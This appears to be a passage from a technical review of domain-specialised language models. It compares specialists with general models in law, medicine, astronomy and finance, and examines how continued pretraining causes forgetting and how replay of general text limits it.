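A Brazilian study, *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025), compared specialised models with matched general ones using Portuguese text, which general models have seen less of. The researchers started from Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. They collected 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages and used classifiers to pick out 8.4 billion tokens each of legal, medical and accounting text. Every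 model then trained for about 58.7 billion tokens, with the specialists going through their own text seven times and the general models going through the whole collection once.

The tests were Brazilian professional exams from 2023 and 2024, including the bar exam and the exam for doctors who trained abroad. The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer letter:

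perplexity = 1 / p(correct letter)

Perplexity is 1 for a model that is certain of the right answer and 4 for one that spreads its probability evenly over four options. The specialised models had lower perplexity than the models trained on unfiltered Portuguese text at every size and in all three fields. The researchers had expected this advantage to shrink with size, because a larger model has room for both general and specialist knowledge. Instead, the gap stayed about the same in law and seemed to widen in medicine and accounting.

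Larger specialised models also learned faster. The legal model with 1.5 billion weights reached its lowest perplexity after 33.6 billion tokens, or four passes over the legal text, while the one with 14 billion weights needed 12.6 billion tokens, or one and a half passes. The general models needed about 54 billion tokens at both sizes, which is 1.6 times as many as the smaller legal model and 4.3 times as many as the larger one. That is close to the end of the run, so the general models may still have been improving when training stopped.

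The specialists might have done better in their own field only because the classifiers picked better-written pages. To check, Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested the models on Portuguese exams in other subjects, and the models trained on unfiltered text did better than the specialists. The specialists' advantage therefore came at least partly from the subject matter of their training text.

The size of the practical gain is less clear. Perplexity can fall without changing which answer a model ranks first, so the results do not show how many more questions a specialist would get right. The researchers also used the exam questions themselves to pick the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), which makes all the models look better than they should. The medical and accounting text was only loosely on topic, because the web collection held so little of either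 that the researchers had to include pages with low classifier scores.

### Astronomy, from losses to gains

Astronomers have built specialised models from several generations of Meta's Llama, and their first attempts made the models worse at astronomy. *AstroMLab 2* (Pan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested the AstroLLaMA models on 4,425 multiple-choice questions, which Google's Gemini had generated from articles in a leading review journal. The training text came from astronomy papers on the preprint server arXiv, mostly their abstracts, introductions and conclusions.

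The team tested each model in two main ways. In the first, the model only had to give the correct letter the highest probability as the next token. In the second, a chat version of the model had to reason and answer in conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Weights | Astronomy text | Next token, base model | Next token, specialist | Chat, general model | Chat, specialist |
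|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Parts of papers | 51.3 | 44.3 | 50.3 | 41.4 |
| 8 billion | Parts of papers | 72.0 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 61.8 |
| 8 billion | Summaries of full papers | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| 70 billion | Parts of papers | 73.9 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 64.7 |

After training on astronomy, the smallest model scored seven points lower on astronomy questions, and the models with 8 billion weights scored about the same as before. Only the largest model, with 70 billion weights, improved, by 2.1 points, or about 93 questions. Every specialised model, including the largest, was a worse chat assistant than the general model.

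Pan and colleagues attribute the chat results to weak fine-tuning. They used about 30,000 example conversations, only a third of them about astronomy, while Meta had tuned its own chat models far more extensively. When they tested the chat version of the largest specialist by next token only, it beat Meta's chat model by 75.4 to 71.4, so it had the knowledge but was worse at expressing it in its chat answers.

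Much of the same team then built AstroSage, using far more text and computation. De Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 3.3 billion tokens from about 250,000 papers, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some 800 textbooks. They left out the review articles on which the test questions were based. They then fine-tuned the model on 2 billion tokens, mostly 8.8 million questions and answers that a language model had written from the papers. Finally, they merged the result with Meta's chat model, giving the chat model a quarter of the weighting.

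AstroSage scored 80.9% on the same questions, against 72.9% for Meta's chat model. Three evaluators who did not know which model wrote each answer preferred AstroSage's in 73% of cases, though they judged only 15 questions. On six general tests, including mathematics and graduate-level science, AstroSage kept most of its base model's ability and was clearly worse only at following instructions. Before the merge, it had trailed Meta's chat model on five of the six.

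The gain cannot be credited to continued pretraining alone, because AstroSage also differed from the earlier models with 8 billion weights in its base model, training text, fine-tuning and merge. Its continued pretraining took about 15,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 32 for the earlier models, although the GPUs were of different types. Pan and colleagues had also reported preliminary results in which training on the full text of arXiv astronomy papers did not improve a model of this size. This suggests that the textbooks and the millions of practice questions are likely sources of the improvement. De Haan and colleagues found that the merge had improved the model's skill in answering questions but had not added astronomy knowledge. An unmerged copy that they fine-tuned on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the same format scored almost the same as the merged model.

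*AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger version of AstroSage, which has 70 billion weights. Its developers mixed general web text into the continued pretraining to limit forgetting, and added examples of step-by-step reasoning to the fine-tuning. On a cleaned set of 3,846 questions, the model scored 89.0%, compared with 82.5% for the Llama model it came from. The smaller AstroSage gained almost as much on this set, rising from 75.7% to 81.9%.

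### German medicine, followed through training

Most studies compare a model before and after specialisation. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (November 2026) tracked the change during training. They took eight Qwen models that already followed instructions, four from the Qwen2.5 generation and four from Qwen3, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. They trained each model on a single pass through 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. They saved 18 checkpoints per model and merged each checkpoint with the original model to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

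The team tested every checkpoint in two ways. For knowledge, it used German versions of medical exam questions. For open-ended answers, it gave the models 216 medical prompts and had GPT-5-mini, a general model from OpenAI, choose the better of two responses without being told which model wrote which. To compare the pace of the two, the researchers fitted a curve to each set of scores:

score after x tokens = start + gain × (1 − e^(−x/τ))

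Here τ is a fitted number that sets how fast the curve levels off. A model reaches 90% of its eventual gain after about 2.3τ tokens (τ × ln 10).

Preference scores reached that point after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and exam scores after 3.5 billion. Preference scores got there first in five of the six models for which both curves fitted well, but six models are too few to be conclusive (p = 0.06). The models' style also changed early by a measure that used no judge. The mix of words in their answers had completed 90% of its shift after 1.9 billion tokens.

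GPT-5-mini also scored separate qualities of each answer. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement rose early and then levelled off, most clearly in the Qwen2.5 models. Factual accuracy kept rising to the end of training and closely followed the exam scores. A lightly trained model may therefore sound like a German doctor before its medical knowledge improves much, and a hospital that judges it by which answers people prefer could stop training too soon.

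#### How far the adapted models caught up

The study then compared each adapted model with the next larger general model in the same family. On exam questions, the adapted Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights reached about 85% of the larger model's accuracy, and those with 4 and 8 billion reached at least 92.5%. These ratios understate the gap, because even a model that guesses gets some fraction of the larger model's score.

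The preference scores give a better sense of the distance, since 0.5 means the two models are level. The 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 improved from 0.07 to 0.16 against the 7-billion-weight version, so it was still far behind. The 7-billion-weight version improved from 0.26 to 0.46 against the 14-billion-weight one, which is nearly level, partly because the larger model was not trained on this German medical text. Doll and colleagues offer the comparison as a guide for a hospital choosing between the two, not as a measure of what the medical text added.

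The gains were uneven. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model hardly improved on the exams, and its preference scores were slightly lower than its original version's. The team also scored the models on 180 German health conversations, using criteria written by physicians. Only two of the eight models scored higher than their original versions, and three of the four Qwen3 models scored lower. Most of the conversations were machine translations, and all the scores were low, but this test is closer to clinical use than the exam questions are.

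#### General scores after specialisation

The same study also tested the finished models on German versions of five general benchmarks, which cover broad knowledge, school science, everyday scenes and school mathematics. The table shows the average score across all five and then the mathematics score alone, in percent.

| Model | Average, original | Average, medical text only | Average, after merging | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, medical text only | Mathematics, after merging |
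|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 26.4 | 26.0 | 27.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.2 | 40.1 | 41.8 | 31.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 50.2 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 44.5 | 40.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 58.9 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 30.3 | 29.8 | 33.2 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 45.0 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 34.6 | 32.3 | 47.5 |
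| Qwen3, 4 billion | 60.3 | 59.7 | 62.4 | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 66.1 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 78.8 | 71.9 | 76.2 |

After merging, every model had a higher average than its original version. Several of the gains were under a point, and most of the large gain for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 came from mathematics. Seven of the eight models had lost mathematical skill before merging, and merging did not fully restore it in the 8-billion-weight Qwen3.

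The averages are good evidence against severe forgetting, but weaker evidence that medical training improves general ability. All five tests were in German, so practice with German could explain some of the gains. The team did not train an otherwise identical model on general German text, a comparison that would have separated the effect of the language from that of the medical content.

### Against larger general models

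Specialised models face a harder test against the strongest general models available. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison in finance. On questions about earnings reports that require arithmetic, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT about 43%. Given five examples, GPT-4 also matched FinBERT, an encoder specialised in financial text, at judging the sentiment of financial news. BloombergGPT kept a small lead in finding names in financial documents. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, so the results reveal little about the effect of training on financial text, but they showed how quickly a stronger general model could overtake an expensive specialised one.

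Jeong and colleagues note a similar result in medicine, where the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights outscored Meditron, a medical model with 70 billion weights, on a public leaderboard of medical question tests. Meditron is based on Llama 2, the previous generation.

AstroSage shows that a specialised model can match the strongest general models, at least for a while. De Haan and colleagues compared its larger version with the leading models of late 2025. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.3%, GPT-5.2 scored 89.4%, AstroSage and Claude 4.5 Opus both scored 89.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.9%. With 3,846 questions, the sampling error on each score is about half a percentage point, so most of these differences are too small to be meaningful. AstroSage was finished in May 2025, so developers of general models took only about half a year to catch up.

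Its test is also narrow, as the questions mostly test recall. Professional astronomers score only about 67% on it. De Haan and colleagues expect more general models to keep an advantage in complex mathematical reasoning and general problem-solving, which astronomers also need in their work.

An earlier German study, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (April 2026), measured how far specialisation in medicine can make up for a model's smaller size. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion weights and one with 24 billion on the same German medical pages, then merged each with its original. The scores are percentages, averaged over four sets of German medical exam questions.

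| Model | Original | After medical text | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion weights | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

Specialisation nearly halved the Qwen model's gap with the general model with 24 billion weights, from 12.9 points to 6.7. The remaining gap was about three points on anatomy and clinical knowledge, but 14.6 points on a set of 500 medical exam questions. When another general model judged open-ended answers, the specialised Qwen model beat the larger one in 31% of comparisons, up from 9% before specialisation, though the judge still usually preferred the larger model.

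Specialising the model with 24 billion weights helped less. Its exam score rose by three points, but the judge preferred the original model's answers. Doll and colleagues suspect that the merging method, which they had not tuned for a larger model, was part of the cause. Specialisation also damaged some of the smaller models' writing. The specialised Mistral model with 7 billion weights mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before specialisation. The Qwen model did not develop this problem.

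### Where specialisation can still pay

If a hospital must run its model on its own machines, and they can handle only 7 billion weights, the German results favour a specialised model over a general one of the same size. That advantage may not last. In the November study, the newer Qwen3 with 8 billion weights gained almost nothing from medical text that had helped Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Jeong and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, medical models built on Llama 3 won fewer comparisons than those built on Llama 2. The larger AstroSage is an exception. It gained 6.5 points over a fairly strong base model, but used far more computation than most hospitals have.

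General models that anyone can download are improving too. On the astronomy test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 84.0% against 81.9% for the smaller AstroSage, and it was also better value on de Haan and colleagues' combined measure of score and cost. The larger AstroSage still outscored every downloadable general model they tested, although DeepSeek R1 came within a point. They estimate that processing the whole arXiv astronomy archive would cost about $1,000 with the larger AstroSage and $10,000 with Gemini 3 Flash.

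Language is another reason to specialise, because English medical training does not necessarily carry over to other languages. BioMistral, an older Mistral model trained further on English PubMed articles, averaged 43.6% on the German exam questions, or 48.2% in its merged version. A newer Mistral model of the same size with no medical training scored 49.7%. Although German is a well-documented language, Doll and colleagues found only 5.1 billion words of medical text among 234.8 billion words of German web pages. Developers might struggle to collect enough medical text to train on in a language with much less text.

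Doll and colleagues do not expect continued pretraining alone to be the best tool where factual accuracy matters most, so they recommend combining it with retrieval. Retrieval software finds relevant passages in trusted medical sources and adds them to the prompt. This can raise accuracy without changing the model's weights, so it carries no risk of forgetting.

The case for specialisation is probably strongest when a model trains on text that developers of general models have never had, such as the hospital notes in Lang1's training data. Lang1 outperformed a general model of its size most clearly when there were few labelled cases, as there often are for a rare condition or a new task.

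## What continued pretraining does to general ability

Most of the specialized models in these comparisons started as finished general models. After continued pretraining, several were worse at tasks they had previously done well, others barely changed, and a few improved outside their field. Much of the difference comes from the state of the starting model and how its developers trained it.

### How training on one field disturbs other skills

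At each training step, the procedure works out how the loss on a batch of passages would change if each weight moved slightly. These slopes, one per weight, make up the gradient. The procedure then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the batch

If every batch consists of medical articles, the gradient reflects only the model's errors on medical articles. But the network has no separate compartment for medicine, and the same weights also help it do arithmetic, recall history and answer in the format a user asked for. For a small step, the effect on general text is roughly

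change in general loss ≈ −learning rate × (general gradient · domain gradient)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. The sum is positive when the changes that help with medical text also help with general text, and general loss then falls. When the sum is negative, general loss rises.

Domain training raises a thoroughly trained model's general loss more than this formula predicts. Long general pretraining brings the model close to a local minimum of its general loss, where the gradient is nearly zero, so the formula predicts almost no change. But the formula leaves out the curvature of the loss, and any small step away from a minimum raises the loss. A poorly trained model is further from a minimum, so domain text may still lower its general loss.

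During general pretraining, later batches correct this kind of damage because they include the text that the model now predicts badly. Domain-only training has no such batches, so the damage can build up for as long as training continues.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a model with 2 million weights. The researchers trained it on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits of the sum. Each time the model learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. They then repeated the experiment, mixing in examples of the earlier tasks that a saved copy of the model had generated. The model kept all four skills, so it was large enough to hold them, and the earlier collapse came from the order of training.

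Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, looked for the same disturbance inside a 1-billion-weight version of Llama. They traced the pathway of connections the model uses to recall facts, then repeated this after each training pass over a collection of Wikipedia articles. After one pass, most of the original connections were no longer part of the pathway.

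### Knowledge that is lost and knowledge that is harder to bring out

Some wrong answers come from models that still have the knowledge, like the coder models that buried their answers in code. A better prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning may fix these cases, so developers need to distinguish them from real losses of knowledge.

Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of ability in one model. They continued pretraining the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. The domain here is a language, but developers use the same training method for medicine or finance. The table also includes the version of Llama 2 with pretraining only. All figures are percentages.

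| Measure | Pretraining only | Chat model | Chat model after Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 78.6 | 78.6 | 77.6 |
| Truthfulness, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Chinese prompts answered in Chinese | 79.5 | 1.0 | 83.5 |
| Repeated four-token sequences, Chinese prompts | 79.6 | 10.3 | 55.2 |
| Toxic output, Chinese prompts | 24.8 | 0.2 | 5.7 |

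The model learned to answer in Chinese, as intended, and its scores on knowledge tests barely changed. But it often repeated itself, produced more toxic text in Chinese and lost most of the truthfulness that chat training had added. On all three measures it moved back towards the pretrained model. Padmanabhan and colleagues later found the same pattern for instruction following and mathematics.

The knowledge tests in this study may understate the damage a user would notice. Li and Lee scored them by checking which listed answer the model gave the highest probability, so the tests could not detect repetition or toxicity, which appear only when the model writes freely. A developer who checked only multiple-choice knowledge would have concluded that the training was harmless.

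Other tests can instead overstate forgetting. Mousavi and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to answer multiple-choice questions without any worked examples, and accepted only exact matches. Accuracy on MMLU and on questions about social situations fell during the first pass over the Wikipedia articles. Some of that fall may come from badly formatted answers, which exact matching marks wrong even when the model has not forgotten the fact. Harmon and colleagues found that their forgetting scores rose sharply when they prompted the Qwen specialists like chat models, without worked examples.

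In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze studied two models on 18 datasets. They found that supervised fine-tuning could make the models forget knowledge and tasks it did not cover, and that it made them much more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Further pretraining reduced this sensitivity. It also improved the models in ways that were not visible at first, which is consistent with Jeong and colleagues' finding that the advantage of medical models over their base models was clearest after fine-tuning.

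### Measurements on code and mathematics models

Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in specialist models that Alibaba had released for general use, on 12 public benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects. They gave the models worked examples where needed, to separate knowledge of the subject from the ability to follow the answer format, and corrected the counts for lucky guesses. "Known before" is the estimated share of questions the general model could answer without guessing. "Forgotten" and "gained" are the shares of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, respectively.

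| Specialist | Known before (%) | Forgotten (%) | Gained (%) | Forgotten, as a share of what was known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 50.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 71.8 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 21 |

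The share of the general model's correct answers that the coder model forgot falls steadily from the smallest coder to the largest. This benefit of size is hard to see in the raw counts because larger models also had more correct answers to lose, and the coder with 14 billion weights forgot the most questions.

The coder models lost some ability in every subject group, and overall they gained slightly less than they lost. Instruction tuning, which almost every chat model goes through, caused about as much forgetting in the same general models (6.7% to 8.5% of questions), but its gains of 8.2% to 11.0% more than made up for the losses. Continued pretraining on code was therefore no more destructive than instruction tuning, but it brought fewer benefits outside its field.

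The mathematics model fared worse. On questions from the humanities and social sciences, it forgot 20.0% and gained 1.6%. It also lost more than it gained on the tests grouped as mathematics, 7.5% against 4.3%, which is surprising for a mathematics specialist. That group consists of multiple-choice questions on school and university mathematics, statistics, econometrics and logic. Harmon and colleagues also had to limit this model to about 4,000 tokens per question, compared with 32,000 for the others. The mix and format of the tests or the token limit could have lowered its scores without any loss of mathematical knowledge.

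The study had no matched general models, and it covers only code and mathematics, two fields with unusually large amounts of text.

The German medical models and the small models trained on company filings also lost little general ability, except that the medical models got worse at mathematics before merging.

### Shortage of room or a fault of training

A network can store only a limited amount of information, and Marek and colleagues cite estimates of two to four bits per weight. If pretraining has already used most of that capacity, the model can learn new material only by overwriting old material, whatever the training method. If capacity remains, forgetting must have another cause, and a better training method should prevent it.

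Marek and colleagues tested this on models with 6 million weights, small enough to fill to capacity. One had trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for getting the best model from a limited training budget, and another on 17,000. Both then trained on Spanish text, with a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier text. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and adjusting the strength of the penalty only changed the balance between the two.

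In a related experiment, the team set a target loss for Spanish and varied the strength of the penalty. Every model reached the target with a weak penalty but forgot much of its English. When the penalty was strong, the small or heavily trained models did not reach the target even after 100 passes over the data. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same English loss.

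Capacity therefore sets a minimum amount of forgetting, but most larger models forget more than that. The team pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then made several passes over 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary training made it considerably worse at general text. With the penalty, it learned the mathematics and forgot very little. LoRA, which many developers use as a precaution against forgetting, learned less than ordinary training and forgot more.

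The penalty also worked on a released model. Marek and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of that loss. Llama 3.2 was pretrained on about 9 trillion tokens, or thousands per weight. By the standards of the small experiments, it should be close to full, but it still had room for Verilog. The tests covered only multiple-choice knowledge, so they don't show whether the model followed instructions as well as before.

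Mousavi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar penalty. Their models either learned new facts and lost general skill, or kept their general skill and learned almost nothing. But the researchers applied the penalty to the same updated Wikipedia articles the models were meant to learn from, whereas Marek and colleagues applied it to other text. Penalizing a model for changing its predictions about an article largely prevents it from learning what the article contains, so the experiment doesn't show that the two goals conflict in general.

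The evidence points to the training method as the main cause of forgetting in models of the size that hospitals and banks use. However, the models that reached capacity were tiny, and it is not clear at what point a model with 7 billion weights would do so.

### Why studies disagree

Harmon and colleagues contrast their results with two earlier ones. Li and Lee found that continued pretraining damaged a chat model's behaviour. In a benchmark published in 2024, most models kept improving, and only those based on Llama 2 declined. The models in that benchmark were trained on 159 domains one after another, drawn from Wikipedia and scientific papers. The GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, improved on average, while Llama 2 with 7 billion weights fell to chance on the test questions and lost much of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

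Part of the disagreement is about what counts as improvement. The GPT-2 models improved on average because they became better at predicting scientific papers, which made up most of the collection. By the end, all four sizes of GPT-2 predicted Wikipedia text worse than at the start.

#### The starting model

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why weak models improve and strong ones decline. They pretrained models with 106 million to 1.7 billion weights on general web text, continued on a collection of knowledge-rich text, and tracked the general loss throughout. They found that it is the sum of two parts:

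general loss = loss after the same amount of further general training + shift

shift = B × (1 − (1 + E × S)^(−β))

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps of domain training, and B, E and β are numbers fitted to the data. The shift starts at zero, grows quickly and then levels off, while the first part keeps falling. The general loss can therefore rise throughout, rise and then partly recover, or rise and then fall below its starting value.

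The outcome depends on how well the model predicted general text before continued pretraining. A model trained from scratch on domain text alone would eventually settle at some level of loss on general text, and Wang and colleagues found that any model trained on that domain text for long enough approaches the same level. If that level were 3.0, to use invented numbers, a weak model that started at 3.3 would eventually improve to about 3.0, and a strong one that started at 2.6 would eventually get worse. GPT-2 had far less pretraining than Llama 2, so it was more likely to improve.

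#### The domain and the amount of text

The further the domain text is from general text, the faster general loss rises. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, legal documents raised general loss more sharply than the knowledge-rich collection, which was closer to the web pages. Distance from general text cannot be the whole explanation, because Mousavi and colleagues found that general scores fell from the first pass even when they trained on newer versions of Wikipedia articles, a kind of text that general models already handle well. One of their models, OLMo, had trained on earlier versions of the same articles. All their models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the articles may have been similar to their pretraining data but very different from the conversations they were trained on last.

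They also trained on far less text than Alibaba or Li and Lee. With 9,171 articles, a model soon has to repeat them. When the team trained the smallest Llama on 100 articles for 100 passes, its recall of the new facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Its general accuracy dropped steeply within the first 5 to 10 passes and never recovered, while the loss on the training text kept falling. Even at its best, the version of Llama with 8 billion weights improved its accuracy on questions about the new facts by only three percentage points.

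More domain training usually worsens a well-trained model's general performance. In the formula, more steps mean a larger S and so a larger shift. Large domain collections help mainly because developers can avoid repeating text. DatologyAI and Apple found the same limit when they mixed scarce domain text into pretraining from the start.

#### Learning rate and replay

The learning rate affects both how much a model learns and how much it forgets. Li and Lee trained two LoRA versions on the same Chinese text, one at ten times the learning rate of the other. The lower-rate version answered Chinese prompts in Chinese 29% of the time, and the higher-rate version 91%. The higher-rate version also repeated itself more (62% of four-token sequences against 24%) and produced toxic text more often (8.0% of cases against 0.8%). The higher rate did more damage mostly because the model learned more, so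 the comparison doesn't show which rate is better for a given amount of learning.

Marek and colleagues trained small English models on Spanish with different learning rates and stopped each one when it reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps and preserved no more English. This fits the formula from Wang and colleagues, in which the shift depends on the sum of the learning rates, so half the rate for twice as many steps moves the model just as far. Tuning the learning rate can therefore prevent some forgetting, but it cannot replace general text in the training data.

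Replay, which mixes general text into the training data, works because the gradient then also corrects errors on general text. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, raising the share of general text reduced the shift predictably. The 2024 benchmark, Li and Lee, and Mousavi and colleagues' basic runs all used no replay.

Wang and colleagues found the same shift at every model size, while Marek and colleagues and Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot less. Different methods probably explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues compared models after the same amount of training, but Marek and colleagues stopped each model when it reached a set loss on the new text, which a larger model may reach in fewer steps.

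### Starting from a heavily trained model

Since the early experiments on continued pretraining, developers have trained small general models for much longer, because small models are cheaper to run. Marek and colleagues mention models trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. Such models score higher from the start but are harder to specialise.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how much harder in more than 450 training runs. They pretrained base models on varying amounts of web text, then continued on varying amounts of code or mathematics, and recorded the loss on the new domain. One formula fitted the results better than the alternatives they tried:

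domain loss = A × D₁^(−a) × D₂^(−(b − c × log D₁)) + E

D₁ is the number of general tokens in pretraining, and D₂ is the number of domain tokens afterwards. A, a, b, c and E are positive numbers fitted to the data. Because of the first factor, a longer-trained base model starts with a lower loss on code or mathematics. The exponent on D₂ determines how quickly the loss falls as domain text is added, and it shrinks as D₁ grows. To illustrate with invented exponents, doubling the domain text removes about 13% of the loss that training can still remove when the exponent is 0.2, but only about 7% when it is 0.1.

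The formula describes learning, not forgetting, and Liew and Kato did not report how general loss changed. Still, a developer who needs more domain tokens to reach the same skill has to take more steps, and each step can do more damage. Liew and Kato cite Springer and colleagues, who saw a similar effect in 2025 when fine-tuning heavily pretrained models. Both teams' results agree with the experiments on tiny models, where heavily trained models forgot more.

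How well a model adapts to a new domain depends on how its pretraining ended as well as how long it lasted. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero near the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss and makes the released model look better. Wang and colleagues found that models whose learning rate had not yet dropped adapted better to a new domain and reached a lower loss on it. They suggest that developers of open models also release a version saved before that final stage. A hospital could then specialise the earlier version and lower the learning rate at the end of its own training.

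Liew and Kato tested small models trained on fewer tokens per weight than many current releases, and they note that their formula has limits at very large token counts, so it may not hold for a model such as Llama 3.2. If it does hold, the best general model on a leaderboard is not necessarily the best one to specialise, because some of its lead comes from the long pretraining that makes further training less effective.

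## Methods that preserve general ability during continued pretraining

Most organisations that specialise a model start from one that is already heavily trained. They then have to limit the loss of general ability while they train on domain text, or restore that ability afterwards.

### Replay

Replay mixes general text into the domain text. The replay share is the fraction of all training tokens that is general:

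replay share = general tokens / (general tokens + domain tokens)

Published figures do not always follow this definition. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, describe one mixture as 20% replay because it adds 10 billion general tokens to 50 billion medical ones, though the general tokens are about 17% of the total. They continued the pretraining of OpenLLaMA, a model with 3 billion weights, using medical text alone in one run and adding replay in others. All of these runs stopped after 50 billion tokens, so those with replay trained on less medical text, yet they did no worse on medicine. The average score on four medical tests was 36.2% before continued pretraining, 37.4% after medical text alone and 39.5% with the 17% mixture. Replay shares of about 9% and 23% gave 37.5% and 38.7%.

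NVIDIA has published a detailed recipe. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) trained two finished general models, with 30 and 120 billion weights, on software-engineering text before fine-tuning them into coding agents. Most of this text was code changes from public projects, whole code repositories and records of AI agents at work. Another 20% of the tokens came from the general mixture used in the last phase of pretraining. The table gives the larger model's general scores, in percent, before any fine-tuning.

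| Group of tests | Before | After 25 billion tokens | After 65 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics | 86.4 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| Code | 80.8 | 80.0 | 79.6 |
| Common sense | 87.5 | 87.1 | 86.7 |

No group fell by more than 1.2 points, and the largest fall was, oddly, in code. A 40% share gave no clear benefit over 20%. The comparison does not include a run without replay, so it cannot show how much of the protection came from the general text. The scores also cover only the first 65 billion of the full run's 280 billion tokens.

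Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, did include a run without replay. They continued pretraining a 12-billion-weight NVIDIA model for 12.4 billion tokens, with legal text as the domain. Every run was the same length, so any general text took the place of legal text. The last column shows the average drop across four groups of multiple-choice tests (knowledge, reasoning, common sense and tasks in several languages), counting any improvement as zero.

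| Training mixture | Held-out legal loss | Rise in held-out general loss | Fall on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.492 | – | – |
| Legal text only | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% replay | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% replay | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% replay | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |

Replay at a 20% share prevented about 85% of the rise in general loss and more than half of the drop in test scores, and the model predicted legal text as well as before. Only the 50% share noticeably slowed legal learning.

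A loss of 5.5 points is much larger than any fall in NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight model at the same replay share. That model was ten times as large as the legal one and training on a field it already handled well. Thede and colleagues' way of averaging also hides gains that might offset the losses. A replay share that protected one model may therefore not protect another.

#### Replay can improve the new task too

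Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can raise domain skill, though developers usually think it lowers that skill. They pretrained models with 150 million weights on general web text, then trained them on 4 million tokens from one of three domains. In some runs they mixed general text into this last stage and shortened the first stage to keep every run at 4 billion tokens.

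They expressed the benefit of replay as data efficiency, which is how many times more domain text a model without replay would need to reach the same held-out domain loss. At the best replay share, data efficiency was 1.87 for instruction-following examples, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. Code also tolerated the least replay. It was the domain furthest from the general text, which had been filtered to remove code.

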